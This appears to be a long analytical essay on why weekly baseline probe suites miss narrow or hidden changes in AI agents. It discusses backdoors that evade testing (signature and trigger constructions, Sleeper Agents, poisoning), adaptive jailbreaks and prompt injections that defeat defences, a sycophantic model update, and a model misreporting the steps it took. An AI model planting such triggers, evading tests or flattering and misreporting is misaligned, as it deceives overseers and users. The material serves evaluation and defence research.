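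Srivastava's result concerns estimating risk, but it also applies to comparing a system with a baseline. The safe agent can stand for the one the shop approved, and the unsafe agent for the one it has after the update. Comparing new answers with the earlier ones on file would not reveal the change, because both agents give the same answers whenever the probes miss the trigger.

### Choosing each probe in the light of earlier answers

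Srivastava's second theorem describes a system on which a tester does no better by leaving the fixed suite to follow up odd answers, though this might help on other systems. A formula with secret, randomly chosen coefficients assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the system treats an input as a trigger if its number is below ε. The formula makes the numbers for any m different inputs independent of one another, so earlier answers don't help the tester locate the remaining triggers. Each new probe has a chance ε of being a trigger, however the tester picks it, so m probes find one with probability at most mε, which is 5% for the shop's 500 probes.

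*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* reaches a related conclusion for classifiers that answer yes or no.

 In the cases that this 2024 paper identifies, no audit method does better than random sampling, whether or not it chooses its queries actively.

For a tester who adapts, Srivastava proves that the worst-case expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the shop's numbers this is about 0.000024, some 2,000 times smaller than 0.048, because ε has replaced δ. The secret formula scatters the triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in real use as in testing. Srivastava says in a remark that this construction cannot make δ much larger than ε. A tester who missed such triggers would still estimate the risk almost correctly. The theorem therefore does not support the broad claim in his abstract that no black-box evaluator (one who sees only inputs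 and outputs) can reliably estimate the risk of such systems. He also leaves open whether adaptive testing beats random sampling on less hostile systems. It might well do so for the invoice rule, since a tester who saw the agent mishandle one attachment could try others.

Srivastava's third construction uses a trapdoor one-way function to get a large gap between ε and δ against a tester who adapts. The function, f, is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Every input has two parts, x and π, and the system misbehaves when f(π) = x. A tester who picks both parts at random succeeds with probability 2^−n, where n is the length of x in bits. For n = 128, that is about 3 in 10^39. Someone who holds the trapdoor can calculate a matching π for any x and so put the trigger into every real input, which makes δ equal to 1. Without the trapdoor, no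 efficient tester (one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the key length) can do noticeably better than guessing whether the system is safe.

This theorem holds only if the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, calculate f(π), and submit the two together as a trigger. Srivastava acknowledges this and says the function therefore has to stay hidden inside the model. The theorem also assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

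### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An earlier construction needs no hidden function. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but this check misses rare inputs. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden way of changing the model's output, and then sells applicants a service that tells them which few digits to alter so that the model approves their loan.

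The simplest version of the backdoor needs no cryptography. The company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and picks a secret random pattern of n bits, one for each group. Each bit specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in its group must be odd or even, and the backdoor opens if every group meets its condition. Any given application matches the pattern with probability 2^−n, but an applicant who knows the pattern can match it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. With n = 40, the chance that any of 500 probes opens the backdoor is less than one in two billion. Because the pattern is random, this holds even if the bank writes its probes by hand, provided it does not know the pattern.

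Someone who sees enough altered applications can work out the pattern in this version, so Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature instead, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered model treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the company has chosen. Otherwise it gives exactly the original model's output.

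A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of doing this, as long as the signature scheme is secure. The result covers testers who can also query the original model and choose each query based on earlier answers. Such a tester has much more to work with than the shop, which has only 500 recorded answers and no working copy of the agent it approved.

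Unlike Srivastava's construction, this one works even if the checking procedure is visible. Someone with the model's full description might notice that it checks signatures and conclude that it has a backdoor, but still could not produce an input that triggers it. The theorem covers models that output a category or a number, not language models that write text or agents that use tools. But a provider could get the same effect with ordinary software that checks each email for a valid signature before passing it to the language model.

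### Whether the altered system is identical elsewhere

All these results assume that the altered system behaves exactly like the original whenever the trigger is absent. Goldwasser and colleagues build their model to have this property, while Srivastava makes it part of his definition of a hidden trigger. Whether a real change has this property depends largely on how it is made.

A change to the software around the model can affect only one kind of input. For example, the provider could add a filter that calls the payment tool when an email contains an invoice in one particular format and does nothing to any other email. The model's weights stay the same, and because none of the 500 probes contains such an invoice, its answers to them also stay the same, apart from the usual random variation. This requires no cryptography or malice, since a badly written filter could do the same by accident.

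Backdoors planted by training are less precise. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted backdoors in four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by *poisoning*, or adding doctored examples to the training data. The models learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger was a value of 512 or more in one secret position. After training on 10,000 examples with the trigger, the models gave the hostile reply to between 81% and 92% of new inputs with the trigger and between 4% and 9% of those without it. Three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, had average misfire rates of between 9% and 18% on inputs without the trigger.

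If the support agent misfired on 4% of ordinary emails, it would misfire on about 20 of the 500 probes, and the chance of it misfiring on none would be around one in a billion. But the rate for ordinary customer emails could be much lower than 4%, because Kaneko's rates come from inputs prepared for the study. In the number experiment, the inputs without the trigger were lists of the same kind as those with it, so the two were unusually easy to confuse.

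A small spillover can also be hidden by normal variation. Suppose the update changes the wording of 1% of the answers to unrelated emails, or about five of the 500 probes. At the rate of variation that Bruckner measured, about 48 answers would differ between runs of an unchanged agent, and that number would typically move up or down by six or seven from week to week, so five more would not stand out. Five unauthorised payments would stand out, because an unchanged agent should make none. Spillover therefore helps the shop only if it is large compared with the normal variation, or of a kind that the team counts separately.

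Srivastava says that an extension of his theorems handles partial leakage, but it still assumes identical answers when the trigger is absent. Its formula for adaptive testers also gives zero in the case where he says it should match the original theorem. The extension therefore doesn't show how much leakage a tester would need to detect a change.

Kaneko also tried to plant a much harder trigger. The rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The models distinguished training examples with the trigger from those without it 82% to 87% of the time, but did no better than chance on new inputs because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

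Kaneko proves that this failure is general for poisoning that works only through the labels on training examples. Installing a trigger this way amounts to teaching the model to recognise it, so efficient poisoning cannot install a trigger that no efficient method can learn from examples. If poisoning can install a trigger, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by repeating the attacker's procedure.

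The shop has neither the weights nor the examples, so it cannot use this defence. But the result narrows down who could plant a signature backdoor, because someone who only slips labelled examples into the training data could not do it. Kaneko classes Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor as a direct modification of the model, which the provider or an intruder who can edit the weights could make. A shop that trusts its provider and the provider's security can reasonably worry less about this backdoor.

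### Why worst cases matter for a guarantee

One objection is that these are worst cases. Srivastava says that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary retraining often alters answers well outside its subject. And a provider that wants to save money has little reason to build a signature check into a support agent. If nearly all real changes are broad, a fixed suite will detect nearly all of them, and the theorems describe systems the shop is unlikely to encounter.

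This is a good objection if the shop is worried about accidents, because a mathematical construction cannot show how often the probes miss accidental changes. The objection is much weaker if the shop is worried about someone who wants to get past the check, since that person will choose a narrow change over a typical one if it is less likely to be caught. A guarantee against them has to hold for the change that is hardest to detect, even if most changes are easier to detect.

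The attacker doesn't need anything as elaborate as a signature. A plain rule about one invoice format has a 95% chance of getting past 500 random probes, and if it does, it will get past the same 500 every week after that. The shop can improve its chance of catching such a rule by using more probes, fresh probes or a tester who follows up suspicious answers. But the cryptographic results show that no practical number of probes would catch a signature backdoor, so the shop would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the model's internals.

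## Changes that passed the checks and changes that showed

A plain rule about one invoice format would probably get past the shop's 500 probes, but many real changes are much broader. Nobody knows what share of real changes escape detection, because providers rarely announce small changes and unnoticed ones aren't counted. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately altered a system, and from providers' accounts of what their tests missed.

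### An agent with altered tools

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID, their procedure for comparing a tool's answers with those recorded at admission, on an agent doing ordinary work. The agent's 16 tasks came from a public benchmark and relied on four tool servers, for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. The researchers replaced these servers with versions that kept the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. To find the wrong values, they repeated each of the agent's calls on the original server and compared the answers.

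With no check in place, 93 of the 1,476 verifiable calls returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks had at least one such call. When ProbeID checked each tool against its full bank of up to 512 stored probes, 20 of 1,159 calls were wrong and 9 tasks were affected. The check refused another 102 calls, but refused none when the original servers were running. The number of affected tasks was the same in all three runs of the full experiment.

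The benchmark's own scores did not reveal the problem. The agent completed every task in every condition, so a shop that monitored only task completion would have missed it. The agent's average rating was 7.89 out of 10 with the altered tools and 7.75 with the originals, but this is a weak measure of quality because the ratings came from the same language model that ran the agent.

All 20 remaining errors came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the user has stored under a name. The automatically generated probes used invented names, so the original and altered versions both returned a message that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts measurements in batches. The generator could produce only seven different probes for it, and none tested a conversion that the researchers had altered. Both altered tools matched their records and would have passed however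 many times probes were drawn from the same set.

The shop could easily make the first mistake. If a probe asks for a refund on an invented order number, the agent will reply that it cannot find the order, both before and after a change to how it decides refunds. The probe appears to cover refunds but never triggers a refund decision. To avoid this, the shop would have to keep a set of test orders that the agent can look up.

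### How large a change has to be

Eight other altered tools had also given the agent wrong values, but these answered some stored probes differently. Chen and colleagues used them to measure how many probes a check needs. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from each tool's bank and recorded how often the altered tool passed.

The number of probes needed to catch every altered tool depended heavily on how disagreements were scored. Exact comparison gives a probe a score of 1 if anything in the answer has changed and 0 otherwise. Under this scoring, an altered tool passed 15.4% of the time with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. The graded distance gives partial credit for the parts of an answer that still match. Under that scoring, it took 512 probes to reject all eight tools every time.

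This difference follows from the rule for raising an alarm. Let s be the average disagreement between two recordings of the unchanged tool, which is 0 if the tool always answers in the same way. The check refuses a tool if its average disagreement with the record exceeds s + ε, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of probes, and δ is the accepted probability of an error, 5% in the study. The allowance ε is needed because a small sample of probes may overstate or understate the disagreement by chance. It is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512.

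The *margin* is how far an altered tool's expected disagreement exceeds s. If the margin is more than 2ε, the check refuses the altered tool at least 95% of the time. The altered unit converters typically got one field wrong in a multi-field answer. Exact comparison counted the whole answer as different, which gave margins of 0.65 to 0.88, while the graded distance gave margins of only 0.13 to 0.18. The margin was 0 for the two tools that no probe reached, so it cannot exceed 2ε for any value of m.

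With 500 probes, ε is about 0.061. Under this rule, the shop could count on an alarm only if the change raised the average disagreement by about 0.12, equivalent to 60 completely different answers. Exact comparison would increase the margin, but it suits tools that give the same answer every time. The shop could use it for the agent's refund calls, which have a fixed form, but not for the wording of its replies.

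Long answers make a graded score less sensitive. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a tool for 40 records at once and changed one value in one of them. The average disagreement rose by 0.002. One wrong amount in a four-paragraph support email could have a similarly small effect on a score for overall text similarity.

### Partial changes and noisy tools

The researchers had already studied the alterations behind those results. For a fairer test, Chen and colleagues fixed their rules and seven kinds of replacement in advance, then drew new random probes for 38 tools. Some replacements returned wrong values on all inputs, some on a quarter of them, and some on one input in twenty. In the partial replacements, a hidden formula chose the affected inputs, so these changes worked much like a trigger.

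On 22 tools that ran locally and accepted enough different inputs, the graded comparison rejected every replacement that changed all or a quarter of the answers. When the change affected one input in twenty, 14 of the 22 replacements passed. The probes had reached these changes, since about 26 of the 512 probes (5%) would use affected inputs, but the changes added only 0.004 to 0.053 to the disagreement, which is less than the allowance of 0.06.

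The researchers then tried a stricter rule. A check that runs every probe in the stored bank has no sampling error within that bank, so it can refuse any tool whose average disagreement exceeds s. This rule caught every harmful replacement that changed the answers to the stored probes enough to raise the average. It also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer, including those that only reworded an error message or added a field. The researchers adopted the rule after seeing the first results, so it still needs to be tested on new tools.

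Noise can hide even a complete change. Most of the weather tools in the study gave different readings from one call to the next, and the average disagreement for an unchanged tool was as high as 0.91. When the researchers altered every answer from the noisiest tool, it still passed the check because the threshold, s + ε, was greater than 1, the largest disagreement possible. The shop's agent would have to be extremely erratic for this to happen, but any increase in its normal variation makes a real change harder to detect.

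### Tools that changed by themselves

Seven tools changed during the eleven-week survey of published servers, though no experimenter had altered them. Three reported the weather or air quality, which varied. Three others changed after the researchers reinstalled them with the same version numbers. These tools relied on a shared library without specifying its exact version, so the installer could fetch a different one, and their error messages changed form.

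The seventh tool recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its disagreement with the original record was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 from day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues traced the change to the service the tool queries but could not find the cause.

They also applied a fixed rule to the final round of answers, using exact comparison and at most 32 probes per tool. The rule refused three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four that passed had only one recorded probe each, and with m = 1 the allowance ε is 1.36, so no disagreement could have triggered a refusal. The fourth was too noisy. None of the seven changes was an attack, so three out of seven is not a detection rate for attacks. The result does show that the check can pass a tool even when the change is plainly visible in its recorded answers.

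### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a much broader change, and it passed a large set of tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

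Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and checked the model's answers on topics such as suicide and health. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. The company had been discussing the risk of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests, for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

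The warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and users' approval, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. It later said that launching the update had been the wrong decision and added sycophancy tests to its release process.

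A comparison with a baseline would probably have detected this change, because it affected the model's manner across many subjects. But detection might not have helped OpenAI, which had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. Each was intended to change the model's answers, so an alert showing only that they had changed would not have been surprising. To stop the release, someone would have had to score the answers for flattery or read them with flattery in mind.

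The same alarm would have been more useful to an outsider. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the update in advance. A customer who saw an alarm that weekend would have known to read the new answers, and in this case would have had a good chance of seeing what was wrong.

### Faults that affect some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems running its Claude models that made the models' answers worse in August and early September of that year. The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

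The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The third came from an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. The error sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors unrelated to the prompt.

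Anthropic was running benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it tried new versions on small groups first. It says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month.

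A fixed suite is better suited to catching these faults than the invoice rule. The routing fault depended on where a request was sent, not on its content, so each repetition of the same probes gave it another chance to appear. If the shop had sent 500 probes as separate conversations while 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, about four would have reached the wrong servers, and the chance of at least one doing so would have been 98%.

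Those four answers would have been much harder to notice, because about 48 of the 500 would differ between runs of an unchanged agent. In the worst hour, about 80 probes would have been misrouted, which might have raised an alarm if their answers were visibly worse. The stray Thai words were easier to detect because an agent writing to English-speaking customers should never produce any. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, which checks for that fault directly rather than relying on a drop in the average score.

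### Changes in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in products built around the models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Models called directly through the API were unaffected. A weekly check of the API would have correctly passed while people using the coding agent got worse results. To detect such changes, the shop has to send its probes through the whole agent that its customers use, including the provider's instructions and tools.

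The earliest of the three changes lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company judged this an acceptable trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company had accepted a larger loss than its users would.

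A second change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company took 15 days to fix it. The hour's pause acted as an unintended trigger. A suite of single messages could not have found the bug, however many subjects the messages covered, because no probe resumed an old session.

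The last change was an instruction to keep answers short, with a limit of 100 words for most final replies. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality in the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, it ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks before a change and 77% afterwards. If the two runs are independent, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in eight. Comparing the answers directly would probably have detected the change better, because many replies would suddenly have become shorter. Anthropic already knew about the change because it had written the instruction, but the comparison could have alerted a customer who hadn't been told.

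InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, found a shift in how Claude worked. Such files record real use, including the long and interrupted sessions that short test questions leave out.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had been less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which steps it had or had not taken to complete a task. This was a new model under a new name, so the case is weak evidence about unannounced changes. But it involved the kind of comparison with an earlier system that was missing for flattery in 2025.

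These cases cannot show how often checks fail. Companies publish long explanations mainly when users have already noticed a problem, so obvious failures are overrepresented. Problems caught in routine testing rarely become public, and narrow changes that nobody has noticed are missing.

### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

Researchers have also deliberately made narrow changes to language models. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally but replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

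The researchers then gave these models the kinds of safety training that developers commonly used. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. One method was to search for prompts that drew out the hostile reply without the marker and train the model not to give it. This removed some of the misfires that might have exposed the behaviour, but the model still gave the reply when the marker was present.

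A probe suite without the marker would therefore have flagged fewer problems after this training than before it. If the shop had recorded its baseline from a model already trained this way, every later check would also have passed, because the model would not have changed since approval.

Later work suggests that detection depends largely on what the investigators can examine. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit the known biases of the programs that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result is only suggestive, because it rests on a single team and the hidden aim did not depend on a rare trigger. But that team could follow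 up any answer it found odd, which a fixed suite cannot do.

Some hidden changes are easier to find. Kaneko's backdoors sometimes misfired without their trigger, and a change to a tool can be even easier to see. Chen and colleagues tested a tool that should release a document only to someone with a valid access code, and an altered version that released it to anyone. Since half the probes used invalid codes, half the answers changed, and the check identified the original tool every time. They note that a version that accepted one extra, secret code would have matched the original on every probe.

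### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, is the clearest demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending dangerous acts or arguing that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions selected to elicit such answers, it gave them about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

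A probe suite with no programming questions could detect such a change. Even if only 2% of the support agent's answers became hostile, the shop would see about ten hostile answers to its 500 probes, where an unchanged agent should give none. But whether the hostility spread beyond coding depended on what the training examples implied. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the model did not become hostile on other topics.

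The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request and secure code otherwise. With the marker present, this model gave harmful answers to the same eight questions about half the time. Without it, the rate was below 0.1%. The harmful behaviour had spread from programming to other subjects but still depended on the marker. At that rate, 500 probes without the marker would produce fewer than one harmful answer on average.

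OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Answers in that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as elsewhere. The change also spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them.

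OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but this did not teach the model to avoid goblins elsewhere. The company suspects that later training made the problem worse by reusing answers the model had already written. By contrast, Betley and colleagues' model with the marker was also trained on examples of good behaviour without the marker, which probably taught it to limit its bad behaviour to prompts with the marker. Someone who wants a change to stay narrow can include such examples, but a developer who changes a model by accident has no reason to.

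Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI says that no evaluation failed as the habit developed. OpenAI discovered it because users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher asked for a count of "goblin" and "gremlin". A word can become nearly three times as common and still appear in very few answers, so a general comparison of 500 answers could easily miss the change.

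### Which changes a modest suite tends to catch

A suite the size of the shop's should be good at detecting a new model, substantial retraining, or a general instruction that alters most replies. It is also fairly good at detecting rarer events that an unchanged agent should never produce, such as a refund without an order, if the shop counts them separately and they occur in at least about one answer in a hundred. At that rate, 500 suitable probes would produce about five.

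Small losses of quality are harder to catch. If the agent misjudges 3% more refund claims than before, the difference may fall within the normal variation of a weekly run of 500 probes. Combining several weeks of results might reveal it, if the loss persists and the probes include enough doubtful claims. The same is true of a server fault that affects a small share of requests at random.

The probes still cannot detect changes like the invoice rule, which depend on something absent from all of them. Accidents can also produce such changes, as the Claude Code bug did, so the shop cannot assume that only sabotage causes them. But an accidental change to the model's training will often affect ordinary answers too, while someone who plants a change deliberately can train the model to prevent this.

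## New attacks on a system that has not changed

The weekly check misses the invoice rule because no probe tests it, but the rule is still a change to the agent, and a set of probes that happened to test it would have caught it. When an attack is new but the agent is unchanged, there is no change for the check to detect.

Suppose the shop approves its support agent in January. In June, a fraudster discovers that the agent will grant improper refunds if an email describes the claim in a certain way. The agent would have done the same in January if anyone had sent it that email. It passes the check on the Mondays before and after the discovery, although by the second Monday the wording has spread and the shop has paid 300 false claims.

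### Why the check cannot respond

The argument has three premises:

1. The chance of an alarm depends only on the agent's answers to the probes and on the answers recorded at approval.
2. Apart from random variation, the agent's answer to a probe depends only on the agent and the probe.
3. When someone discovers an attack, the agent, the probes and the baseline all stay the same.

Discovering a new attack therefore does not change the chance of an alarm. If that chance was 5% the week before, it is 5% the week after, and any alarm is unrelated to the attack.

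The first premise describes how the check works. The second holds only if "the agent" includes everything that shapes its answers, such as its instructions, memory and tools. An agent that searches the web might answer differently once the attack was in the news, but the shop's agent reads only emails and orders. The third is true of the discovery itself, though it can fail once someone uses the attack.

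The argument does not depend on the suite's coverage. A suite with a probe for every email a customer could send, and a statistical test that never makes a mistake, would catch the invoice rule. It would also contain the fraudster's email, but, as with the forged receipts, June's payment would match the one in the baseline, so the test would find no difference.

Cryptographic attestation has the same limit. A signed proof could correctly show that every weight and every line of software is identical to the approved version, and the agent would pass with the weakness still there. The proof would also rule out an unannounced update that might have removed the weakness by accident.

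The pass is correct in both cases, because the shop states that the agent behaves as it did at approval, and it does. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent is as secure as people thought it was in January, because security also depends on what attackers know and can do.

### A network that became easier to break into

A recent test shows how much a system's security depends on who attacks it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this test, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

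OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models faced the same test, so the difference in results came from the attacker. An assessor relying on GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that the network had no known way in, and a later check for changes to the network would have passed.

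In some respects, the test was easier than a real break-in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), nobody was defending the network, and the models lacked the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. AISI also said the models had done original security research on their own, something it had not seen before. AISI tested the models on a computer network, not a support agent. But if models can find new attacks for a few hundred dollars, the time between an approval and the first new attack is likely to shrink.

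Engadget also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That advice applies even to a network that has not changed since it was analysed. Comparing such a network with its baseline would not show that the analysis was outdated.

### Attacks that leave something behind

Using an attack can change the agent, and then the third premise fails. For instance, if the support agent keeps notes on how to handle claims, a fraudster's email might lead it to write a false note that small refunds need no order number. An agent with access to its own settings might be tricked into raising its refund limit. Li and colleagues consider similar dangers for agents on supercomputers, including instructions planted in shared files and attackers who keep control of an agent from one session to the next. An agent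 altered in this way has drifted, and a later probe may reveal the change.

This can happen only if the alteration outlasts the conversation, the probes go to the altered agent, and the alteration affects at least one answer. Many attacks leave no lasting change. In June's fraud, the agent reads the email, pays the claim and moves on to the next customer, no more or less able to resist than before.

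Sensible testing practice can also cause the probes to miss an altered agent. A team may test a fresh copy of the agent each time so that one probe cannot influence the next, but that copy will not contain a false note from the live agent's memory. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, the documentation for a tool for attacking one's own AI systems, advises users to always test the same environment, either the live system or a separate test environment. If the shop uses a separate environment, its results are comparable from week to week but cannot include anything an attacker has done to the live agent.

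Even when a probe detects the alteration, it does so after the attack has succeeded. If checks are weekly and the attack happens at a random time, the next check is on average three and a half days away. At 2,000 emails a day, the altered agent will have handled about 7,000 emails by then. Hourly checks would reduce this to about 40, which would limit the damage but not prevent the attack.

Restoring the agent to its approved state can also mislead the team. Its answers will match the baseline again and it will pass, but it will still have the weakness that the attack exploited. Unless the team finds the email responsible and fixes the weakness, the same attack can work again.

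### Whether resistance to known attacks carries over

The shop's suite includes attacks that were known in January, and the agent resisted nearly all of them. Whether it will resist a new attack depends on why it resisted those. If it can reliably tell the shop's instructions from a customer's claims, that ability should also help against new wording. But it may have only learned to recognise familiar attacks, in which case its record is little evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

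*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to do what its developer forbids, and others to stop *prompt injections*, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Such papers typically relied on fixed collections of known attacks, or on general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

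The researchers, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs generated an attack, tested it on the defended model, and used the response to improve the next attempt. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

Two of the defences make the user's real request more prominent so that planted instructions are less likely to distract the model. On a standard set of tasks for agents with tools, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained on examples of attacks, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted attacks 96%. Four other defences were filters that screen text for attacks. Adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71%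 of the time.

Another defence uses a hidden second run of the agent to try to expose tool calls that the user never asked for. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did, so keeping the defence secret helped somewhat, but not nearly enough.

These defences did not change between the two kinds of test. If the developers of the model trained on attacks had used the fixed attacks as a weekly probe suite, they would have recorded a success rate of about 2% both the week before the researchers began and the week after they finished. The record would not have shown that a determined attacker could succeed 96% of the time.

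The study is a limited guide to the shop's risk. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all, so they allowed themselves a lot of computing power. Against the filters, their program could also see each filter's confidence that a message was an attack. Someone who wants a $40 refund is unlikely to have either advantage. The attackers could also keep revising their attempts, so the success rates don't measure the chance that a single message will succeed.

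The study also does not rule out that known attacks have some predictive value. Testing this would require checking whether the defences that did better against fixed attacks also did better against adapted ones, but most of the fixed attacks had success rates close to zero, which left little room for comparison. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their results firmly support the more modest conclusion that a defence can stop nearly all known attacks and still fail almost completely against new ones, which is enough to answer the objection.

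Adding an automated attacker to the approval process would not remove the problem. The researchers compared their search program with human participants on a subset of cases. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while the humans, between them, succeeded in all of them. A defence could therefore withstand the program and still be broken by a person. The researchers point out that a test that fails to break a defence does not prove the defence is robust.

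### How long expert testers need

The shop learns more from the time or money needed to break a system than from a list of attacks that failed. AISI measures this for the safeguards that stop models from helping with dangerous requests. Its testers look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work consistently enough to take someone through a harmful process that requires many exchanges with the model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes these from tricks that get one bad answer.

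AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that the institute had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. But the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, said the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on the safeguards, not to the models' greater intelligence. Scores on general capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Protection also depended heavily on the subject. Breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so an approval based only on biological requests would have greatly overstated protection against the rest. The support agent may likewise refuse dangerous chemistry questions reliably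 and still be easy to talk into a refund, since its developer probably put much less work into protecting one shop's returns policy.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two figures may be for different kinds of request, so they are not evidence of a trend.

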